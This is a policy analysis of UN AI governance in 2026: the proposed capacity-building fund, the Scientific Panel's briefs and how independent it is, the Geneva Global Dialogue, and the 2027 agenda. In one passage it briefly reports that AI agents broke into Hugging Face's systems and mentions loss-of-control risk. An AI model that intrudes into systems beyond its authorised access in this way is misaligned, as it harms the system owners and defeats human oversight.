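The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked and developing, or small developing islands. Shared equally among them over four years, the larger fund would provide

$3 billion ÷ 92 ÷ 4 = $8.2 million per state per year.

| Size of fund | Per state per year, over two years | Per state per year, over four years |
|---|---|---|
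| $1 billion | $5.4 million | $2.7 million |
| $3 billion | $16.3 million | $8.2 million |

Some of the 92, such as Singapore and Kazakhstan, don't need this kind of help. If the fund concentrated on the 44 least developed countries, each could get about $17 million a year.

At 2025 prices, $8.2 million would buy about 260 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with nothing left for electricity or engineers. That is a tiny fraction of what a frontier laboratory's data centre holds, but the fund isn't meant to compete with one. The same sum could pay for a small testing team, some rented computing and a serious effort to collect data in local languages, though not for repairs to the power supply as well.

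Equal shares would be odd. Guterres expects the minimum to be of similar scale in most countries at first, but $8.2 million would be roughly $800 per person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, and six cents per person in Ethiopia, which has more than 130 million. Some costs are fixed, since a country of any size needs at least one person who can read an AI contract. But Ethiopia would need far more than Tuvalu to train its teachers and nurses.

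The proposed funding sources are inventive but unreliable. Technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $750 million a year would take $1.5 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $7.5 trillion at the lower. The United Nations report cites the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, an average of about $130 million a year. But France and other governments required airlines to collect that charge, while the technology platforms' donations would be voluntary. The Cali Fund's $7,085 suggests that voluntary donations from companies may raise little.

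Another idea is to sell bonds backed by donors' legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, as governments have done for vaccines. Vaccines protect children for years, but the chips in a data centre may be out of date in about five years, so donors could still be paying for equipment long after it had been discarded. Bonds would suit training and data better, although the report recommends them particularly for data centres.

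### Promises and payments

The fund has a target but, as far as the public record shows, no money. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for it to be set up, and UN India says the fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". In July the South Centre was still asking governments to set it up. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the Global Digital Compact's promise on AI financing, lists only one milestone, the delivery of Guterres's report, which is marked as completed.

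Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the organisers expected pledges but planned no negotiated agreement. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the resulting Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for several countries to share. This makes sense for small states, because if ten islands each bought a few servers, each would need its own cooling system and maintenance team.

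Guterres, the fund's most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), and his successor will have to decide whether to continue to seek support for it.

Money for similar work exists elsewhere. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (Pollard, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion over two years for AI in health, education, farming and local languages. That is as much as the smallest version of the UN's fund, but the foundation will spend it on its own priorities, and recipient governments have no vote on its board. Supporters of a UN fund can also point to gaps in coverage. An African summit resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but even if that money appeared and reached all 54 African countries, it could leave out 48 vulnerable states in other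 regions. Guterres's report warned that several recent announcements did not make clear who would pay.

### What the Scientific Panel found

The UN's Scientific Panel published a thematic brief on capacity-building just before the Bridgetown summit. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the main finding is that access to AI does not by itself ensure that a country benefits. Countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to test what they buy. The Panel considers counts of computers, models and trainees an incomplete measure of capacity. By that standard, programmes that mainly report such counts give an incomplete account of their results.

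According to the brief, as reported in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), about two billion people, roughly 24% of humanity, were offline in 2026. In the second quarter, 28.8% of the working-age population in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. This gap in use is large but smaller than the gap in computing power, probably because anyone with a phone and a connection can use a free chatbot. The figures don't measure the quality of the chatbots people used.

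The Panel found substantial gaps in how well AI models perform across languages, and models do considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. The Gates Foundation gives an example from Malawi, where a model could translate a pregnant woman's words for "my waters have broken" as saying she had "thrown away water". A nurse who relied on that translation might send home a woman in labour. The Panel proposes that countries write test questions with native speakers and try each system on them before public services adopt it.

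UNDP's Local Language Accelerators already help universities and communities create language data and tools, such as programs that recognise speech or digitise old texts. About 1.2 billion people rely on languages with few digital resources, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*. The Panel found in its brief that data has the greatest potential for reuse but attracts the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). This is a reason to spend more on language data. A good set of Chichewa recordings, for example, can be used by a clinic this year and a farm adviser next year, and will still be useful when today's models are obsolete.

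The Panel also found documented benefits from AI tools for specific tasks in health and farming. Tuberculosis screening software is one task-specific tool with UN support. It reads a chest X-ray and quickly scores how likely the patient is to have the disease, according to a United Nations article. The WHO has recommended it for screening adults since 2021.

The WHO also helps national programmes calibrate the software for local conditions. Each programme has to choose the score above which a patient gets a laboratory test. A low threshold finds more cases but sends more healthy people for testing, and the right balance depends on how common the disease is and how many tests the country can afford. Because this capacity-building addresses a particular problem and produces a result that a health ministry can count, it is much easier to defend than a general course on AI literacy.

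The brief is hard to reconcile with the tiers in A/79/966, which put training large models at the top, in tier 4. The Panel thinks countries can also use existing systems or adapt open ones, and should choose based on the problem they want to solve. By that standard, a country that uses AI to read X-rays well has not fallen short just because it never trains a foundation model.

### Rival agencies, stalled pilots and borrowed technology

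UN agencies depend heavily on voluntary contributions, so each has a reason to offer donors its own AI programme. Guterres's report lists duplication, competition between funds and poor fit with countries' needs among the risks of the growing number of initiatives. The report asks for up to $3 billion even though it acknowledges that funders lack a shared understanding of "which measures effectively close AI capacity gaps".

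Defenders of the agencies can argue that some of the overlap is healthy, since each agency works with its own kind of ministry and could not easily do another's job. Guterres proposes a platform where funders would share plans every quarter and agree on common measures of impact. The platform would have no power over their money, so an agency could still duplicate another's work. It would be better for donors to refuse to pay for a second assessment of a country until its government had acted on the first.

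The UN is also building a network of national centres for AI capacity-building. Fourteen countries had nominated institutions by the New Delhi summit, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Kenya and Vietnam, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The network has since grown, but nominations show only that governments are interested. It could reduce duplication if the centres share courses and equipment, or it could become another layer of administration.

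The second complaint is about pilots that never grow. A donor pays for a prototype, the team presents it at a conference, and the money ends before any ministry adopts it. The report acknowledges this risk too. BMZ Digital.Global (2026) offers more practical lessons from FAIR Forward, a German programme. It advises anyone repeating the programme's work to begin with a partner that can stay involved and pay for continuation, arrange technical mentoring early, and plan for reuse from the start. It also advises helping start-ups publish their code instead of making publication a strict condition of support, since a small company may need to sell something to survive.

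A similar criticism is that the UN relies too much on workshops. Speakers in a discussion reported in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* wanted governments to share test results and buy AI together. A small country struggles to win audit rights alone, a problem training can't solve, but fifteen countries with one contract might get them.

Dependence on vendors is the hardest of these problems. A/79/966 suggests that companies could provide services at cost or at below-market rates "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A university that teaches with a company's free cloud credits will produce graduates who know that company's products, and switching providers when the credits run out will be expensive. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco and Adan, 2026) warns that poorer countries could become locked into technological dependency.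 Open models only partly solve this problem because they often run on infrastructure that a few corporations control, as two civil society coalitions point out in an article from Third World Network.

Supporters reply that refusing the companies' help would leave many countries with nothing, and that a good contract can limit the damage. It could let the country move its data and adapted models elsewhere, in a format other suppliers can read, and set in advance the price it will pay after the discount ends. The Panel also thinks that open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data can produce useful language models at modest cost. Rented computing is easier to replace than a system designed around one supplier.

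Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a member of the Scientific Panel, leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. In Global Issues' *Africa needs its own AI solutions, not borrowed ones, says expert* (2026), he urged African countries to identify their problems before choosing technology, infrastructure and data. This is good advice, and critics of access as a goal have made similar arguments. But even this advice on independence comes from a vendor's employee, and it would be easier for a ministry to follow if the people helping it define its problem had no commercial interest in the answer.

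### How to find out

A convincing study would compare countries that got help with similar countries that didn't. Since the fund can't start in 92 countries at once, it could choose the first 46 by lottery and admit the rest later. Researchers would compare the two groups before the second group joined. Countries like Chile, which are able to act anyway, tend to volunteer first, and a lottery would keep that from skewing the comparison.

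But 92 countries is a small sample. If 20% of the waiting countries would pass an AI law within three years without help, about 48% of the countries with help would have to pass one for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the programme's effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. The study would probably miss a rise from 20% to 35%, which would be enough to make the programme well worth having. Laws are also a poor measure of success if nobody enforces them. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of OECD members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

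Trials within countries would be more informative, because there are many more hospitals and schools than governments. A health ministry could randomly assign district hospitals to three groups. The first would get tuberculosis software alone. The second would get the software with training, calibration and technical support. The third would spend the same amount on ordinary care, such as more laboratory tests or another radiographer. After eighteen months, researchers would count how many people with confirmed tuberculosis had started treatment and how many had died.

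Courses could have a simpler test. When more officials apply than a course can take, organisers could choose participants by lottery and, six months later, give every applicant a supplier's contract with several hidden flaws. If the trained officials found no more flaws than the others, their certificates would be weak evidence of skill. In computer security, high-income countries have 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries only six, according to the World Bank figures that Gill cited before Bridgetown. A new team is an output. Evaluators could get much closer to measuring an outcome by staging a mock attack and timing how long the team takes to contain it.

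Guterres's report already recommends independent evaluations, open data and yearly public reports on AI's effects on development. One percent of a $3 billion fund would provide $30 million for this, enough for a good number of trials. The evaluators should publish their plans in advance and answer to someone other than the agency they evaluate.

The hospital trial would also test the Panel's claim that access alone is not enough. If hospitals with training and support did no better than those with software alone, the UN would have to rethink the purpose of its courses. If neither group did better than the hospitals that bought more laboratory tests, the ministry should buy tests rather than software or training.

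## Can a universal forum act?

UN agencies could run courses and readiness assessments without a new forum. Governments created the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in August 2025 to help them all agree on what AI is doing and how to respond. Since then, the Panel has issued a preliminary report and some shorter papers, and the Dialogue has held one two-day meeting, which its co-chairs summarised in 18 pages.

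### How governments negotiated resolution 79/325

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, wrote in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the contentious issue in the talks was how far to separate the Panel from governments. Developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and a larger part in nominating its experts. Northern states strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

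Both sides had a reasonable case. A government that helped choose the Panel's questions will find it harder to ignore the answers, and a ministry in Malawi might ask about problems that few researchers in California study. But a government that sells surveillance systems could use the same influence to steer the Panel away from surveillance. The text that the UN General Assembly adopted largely follows the Northern states' position. The Secretary-General draws up the list of 40 experts after an open call, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the Assembly appoints them.

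Governments agreed more easily on protecting the Panel from large technology companies, which fund much AI research. They also wanted to protect it from the UN itself. Oweke writes that UN agencies lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at other agencies' expense. Governments therefore didn't want the UN's digital technology office to run the Panel's secretariat, and asked for support from across the UN system instead. The secretariat ended up in that office anyway, according to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026).

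Negotiators had reached a fourth revised draft by mid-July 2025, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August. To get that consensus, the negotiators left out how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. Oweke calls the text vague and attributes the vagueness to political expediency.

The consensus lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States, which had let the Panel be created, voted against the proposed members, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not take part. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour.

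### The Panel and its predecessors

The obvious comparisons are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES.

| | AI panel | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per assessment | One year | Six to seven years | About three years |
| Government approval | None in the resolution | Governments approve the summary for policymakers | Governments approve the summary for policymakers |
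| Who decides the rules of procedure | Not specified | All member states | All member states |

The AI panel needs to work quickly. The slower estimate in its preliminary report was that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, task length would double twelve times, growing about 4,000-fold, during one seven-year IPCC cycle. The panel's 40 experts finished the preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and their first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

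Working faster leaves less time for checking. Long cycles give outside scientists time to check several drafts for mistakes. Oweke notes that the AI panel's thematic briefs get even less scrutiny than its annual reports.

Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. The AI panel's co-chairs, by contrast, only have to hear governments' views, at Assembly sessions held up to twice a year. At a session in June 2026, the UAE Mission to the UN praised the drafting process and listed its priorities for Geneva, but it had no power to change the text.

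This freedom probably made the Panel more candid. The Panel would have struggled to keep its warning that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" if governments, including the United States, had to approve the report line by line. But the same freedom also lets any government treat the report as the opinion of 40 individuals.

### Who sits on the Panel and who pays for it

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, which makes Oweke doubt that governments can keep company influence out. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The four can't outvote the other 36, and they may know things about frontier models that academics don't. They might still hesitate to endorse a finding that would hurt their employers, and the public can't tell whether this has happened.

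Tucker, Dignum and colleagues of Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism two days after the Panel presented its report in Geneva. The Panel names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It doesn't give the amounts or conditions, and it hasn't published its members' individual interests. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

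They also object to the Panel's methods. Its report presents a broad consensus and notes that no member endorses every point, but it doesn't show where members disagreed. The report criticises developers for testing their own models, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. It also gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining why. Tucker and colleagues point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members.

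The Panel's emphasis on loss of control is easier to defend than the lack of explanation for it. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that same summer, and a global panel that treated loss of control as a minor topic would now look careless. But readers still need to know how the Panel ranks risks, especially if they disagree with the ranking.

Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended the Panel, so this criticism comes from someone who wanted it to exist. Most of the proposed remedies are inexpensive. The Panel would publish its methods, its disagreements and its members' interests, and a standing committee would decide when a member must stay out of a discussion. Donors would pay into a common pool, and the secretariat would have no influence over the science. Such measures have precedents, including the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of its experts' interests.

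Secretary-General António Guterres has called the Panel "fully independent". Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, defended it in more detail when they launched the report, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Bengio said the Panel decided not to recommend policies because doing so would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that members with evident differences had found a shared language in the science, and she hoped the report would help governments do the same.

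That is a good answer to the fear that governments will use the Panel for their own ends, but it doesn't address the questions about money and employers. It also disappoints people who want the Panel to take sides. The Manushya Foundation (2026), a campaign group, complained that the report describes harms in detail but not who profits from them. The group wants the Panel to make the ownership and business model of large technology companies its central finding.

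### Who came to Geneva

Accounts of the first Global Dialogue disagree about how many countries attended. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN members sat at the same table, while Richardson, who attended, puts the number at about 100 in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*.

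The best attendance figure is 163, because it counts national delegations and comes from the meeting's organizers. The UN's page on the Dialogue also gives this number. Counts above 170 may include countries represented only by a company or campaign group. The figure of 193 is the number of UN members entitled to attend, so about 30 governments, or roughly one in six, sent no delegation. Still, far more governments attended than the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

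Accounts also conflict on whether the United States took part. Aneja and Gupta write of its "absence", but also describe it more cautiously as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech, which an attendee also summarised in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. The United States was therefore present, but at a low level for a meeting that Iceland's president and dozens of ministers attended. Strickland argued that governments should adopt AI themselves and treat industry as a full partner, because companies often understand the technology better than governments do.

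The United States has fairly consistently refused to accept AI rules from the UN, though it isn't boycotting the process. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a UN debate that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. He repeated the message in New Delhi the following February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June a State Department official left a small opening, opposing global standards but seeing value in coordinating on harms that are already happening, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

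### What governments said and what they agreed on

The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon, shows how different the ministers' starting points were. Malawi's minister complained that countries like his "lack the scale" but have to meet the same high standards as others. Indonesia's minister asked for "capacity before compliance". Germany's minister wanted developers to build in safety from the start and announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI. Thailand's minister offered the country as a place to test governance rules.

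Human rights divided governments, but not neatly along North-South lines. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the G77, Türkiye or Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all invoked human rights law, though Uruguay left this part of its position out when it delivered the G77's statement. The scholars think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

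The co-chairs' summary, which came out in September, identified four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if governments also weigh its risks and build capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can benefit, and closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
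- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

Most delegations could have accepted all four points before the meeting. None of the points mentions frontier models, loss of control or any duty for the companies that build AI, although several speakers raised these dangers and the Panel had just reported on them. The co-chairs were recording their own observations, so no government has formally agreed even to this list. The underlying problem, according to the Center on International Cooperation, is that including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

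### Governments or the people they govern?

The ITU, which helped organise the meeting, promised every government an equal seat, with developing countries taking part "not as observers". This was largely true in the plenary, where the minister from the Maldives, a country of about half a million people, spoke on the same terms as the minister from Germany.

But the seats belong to governments. Mali's minister spoke on behalf of "the transitional government and the people of Mali". General Assimi Goïta, who leads that government, came to power through military coups. A Malian journalist who fears AI surveillance may not feel that this speech included her, and her best chance of being heard in Geneva was through a campaign group.

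In their joint report, published by the Global Network Initiative, the five campaign coalitions praised the co-chairs for bringing in many kinds of participants, but found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that there were few opportunities to talk directly with governments. Some of their requests suggest practical problems. They want help with visas, confirmation for everyone on a speakers' list, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way to contribute for people who can't attend or don't get to speak.

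Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had predicted some of this, noting that meetings in Geneva and New York create travel costs and visa barriers for people from the Global South. Attendance at the next session will depend on American visas. Online consultations help, but participants can't question a minister through a written submission.

The chair closed the governments' segment on the second afternoon while some delegations were still waiting to speak, and invited governments to email their statements. Three-minute speeches from all 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours. Giving campaigners half of a two-day meeting, as the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted, would require most governments to give up their speeches.

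Companies had good access. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave one of three keynote speeches before the closing panel, and Iceland's president and a campaigner from the Association for Progressive Communications gave the others. Four days before the Dialogue, the ITU had also helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues describe its members as a mix of national leaders, heads of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission is a small-group forum inside the UN system, and its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

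Aneja and Gupta propose formal ways for affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities, and regular regional meetings with their own resources. This would help, but governments would still decide what to do with the evidence. A universal forum represents people about as well as their governments do. Small-group forums have the same weakness and also exclude most governments, so this doesn't make them a better choice. Still, the weakness is a reason to be careful when UN officials describe a meeting of governments as the voice of humanity.

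### Is it only talk?

Universal forums have produced binding agreements in other fields. In 1987, governments negotiating under the UN Environment Programme agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it at first, every UN member eventually joined, and production of the worst chemicals almost stopped. UN negotiations also produced the high seas agreement.

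In those cases governments had told their diplomats to write a treaty, but they have given the Global Dialogue no such task. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls it a "non-negotiating format" for exchanging good practice. The Dialogue can't pass rules, inspect a laboratory or punish a company. It also has no new money from the UN's regular budget, and its mandate excludes military AI. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* states that the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

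Critics are therefore right that Geneva produced only talk, but governments designed it that way. Six months before the meeting, Camelli and de Mooij had proposed a roadmap that would include a common way of testing frontier models, a plan for sharing access to computing power, and minimum standards for what developers must disclose. They also warned against two days of scripted national statements, and such statements took up much of the second afternoon. Governments adopted no part of the roadmap in Geneva, although the proposal's deadline for completing it was the second Dialogue.

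The UN did use the meeting to launch an improved catalogue of its AI work, which lists more than 1,000 initiatives. A UNESCO official told delegates that 66 UN bodies had 623 initiatives on AI capacity-building, and that only 87 initiatives involved more than one body. The catalogue may help a ministry find a training course, but the figures show how little the agencies work together.

Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, argued at the closing session that the UN's unique advantage is the "legitimacy of its universality". Britain's minister wanted the UN to help all countries build a common understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, connect existing principles and get the expertise they need. In Tanner and colleagues' discussion, one speaker said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, without creating new frameworks.

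Shared evidence can affect conduct without a treaty. For example, the Panel has already defined loss of control. A regulator in Brussels could use that definition in its safety guidance and a ministry in Nairobi could use it in a contract, and a developer would then face similar questions in both places. Over time, a company that refused to answer would look evasive. This works best when a large market adopts the definition, because losing a contract in Nairobi would matter less to a company than losing access to Europe.

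Aneja and Gupta reply that researchers documented many of AI's harms long ago, so enforcement is what's missing. They are right about harms such as biased welfare software. Evidence is more useful for frontier risk, where governments still disagree about the basic facts, but it can't make governments act if they benefit from waiting.

The creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows that a universal forum also needs the support of the leading powers. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) points out that nuclear inspections seemed politically impossible in 1953, when Washington and Moscow held most of the capability. The agency was operating four years later, because both had decided that being able to see each other's activities was better than secrecy. Twelve governments drafted its statute, and a conference of 81 approved it in 1956, which gave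 the agency legitimacy. Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in letting international inspectors into its AI laboratories, and the American laboratories belong to private companies with secrets of their own.

### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. The president of the General Assembly appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026, giving them about six and a half months to prepare. The Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting.

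The new co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors, who only had to summarise a discussion. They must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the UN General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue. The Assembly scheduled the review for its eighty-second session, which doesn't open until September 2027, though Tanner and colleagues place it at the same time as the New York meeting.

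Tanner and colleagues also report a view that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution is less definite, since it makes the Dialogue annual but fixes the venue only for 2026 and 2027. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, so they could still be serving after the forum they report to has ended.

Child protection is the easiest subject to agree on. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva, and the European Union, Indonesia and Iraq all raised the issue. A common definition of a serious AI incident would do more to address frontier risk. California and New York have already coordinated on how to define AI incidents, and the OECD has a classification that the UN could borrow. A shared definition would not oblige anyone to report incidents, but it would let the Panel compare them across countries. Washington might also accept it, given the State Department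 official's interest in real-world harms.

Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. If the two countries don't cooperate, the co-chairs can look for wording weak enough for everyone to accept. Supporters of stronger wording could instead put it to a vote at the Compact review, where they might win as easily as they won the vote on the Panel's members. Most of the world would then support the text, but the country with most of the frontier developers would have rejected it.
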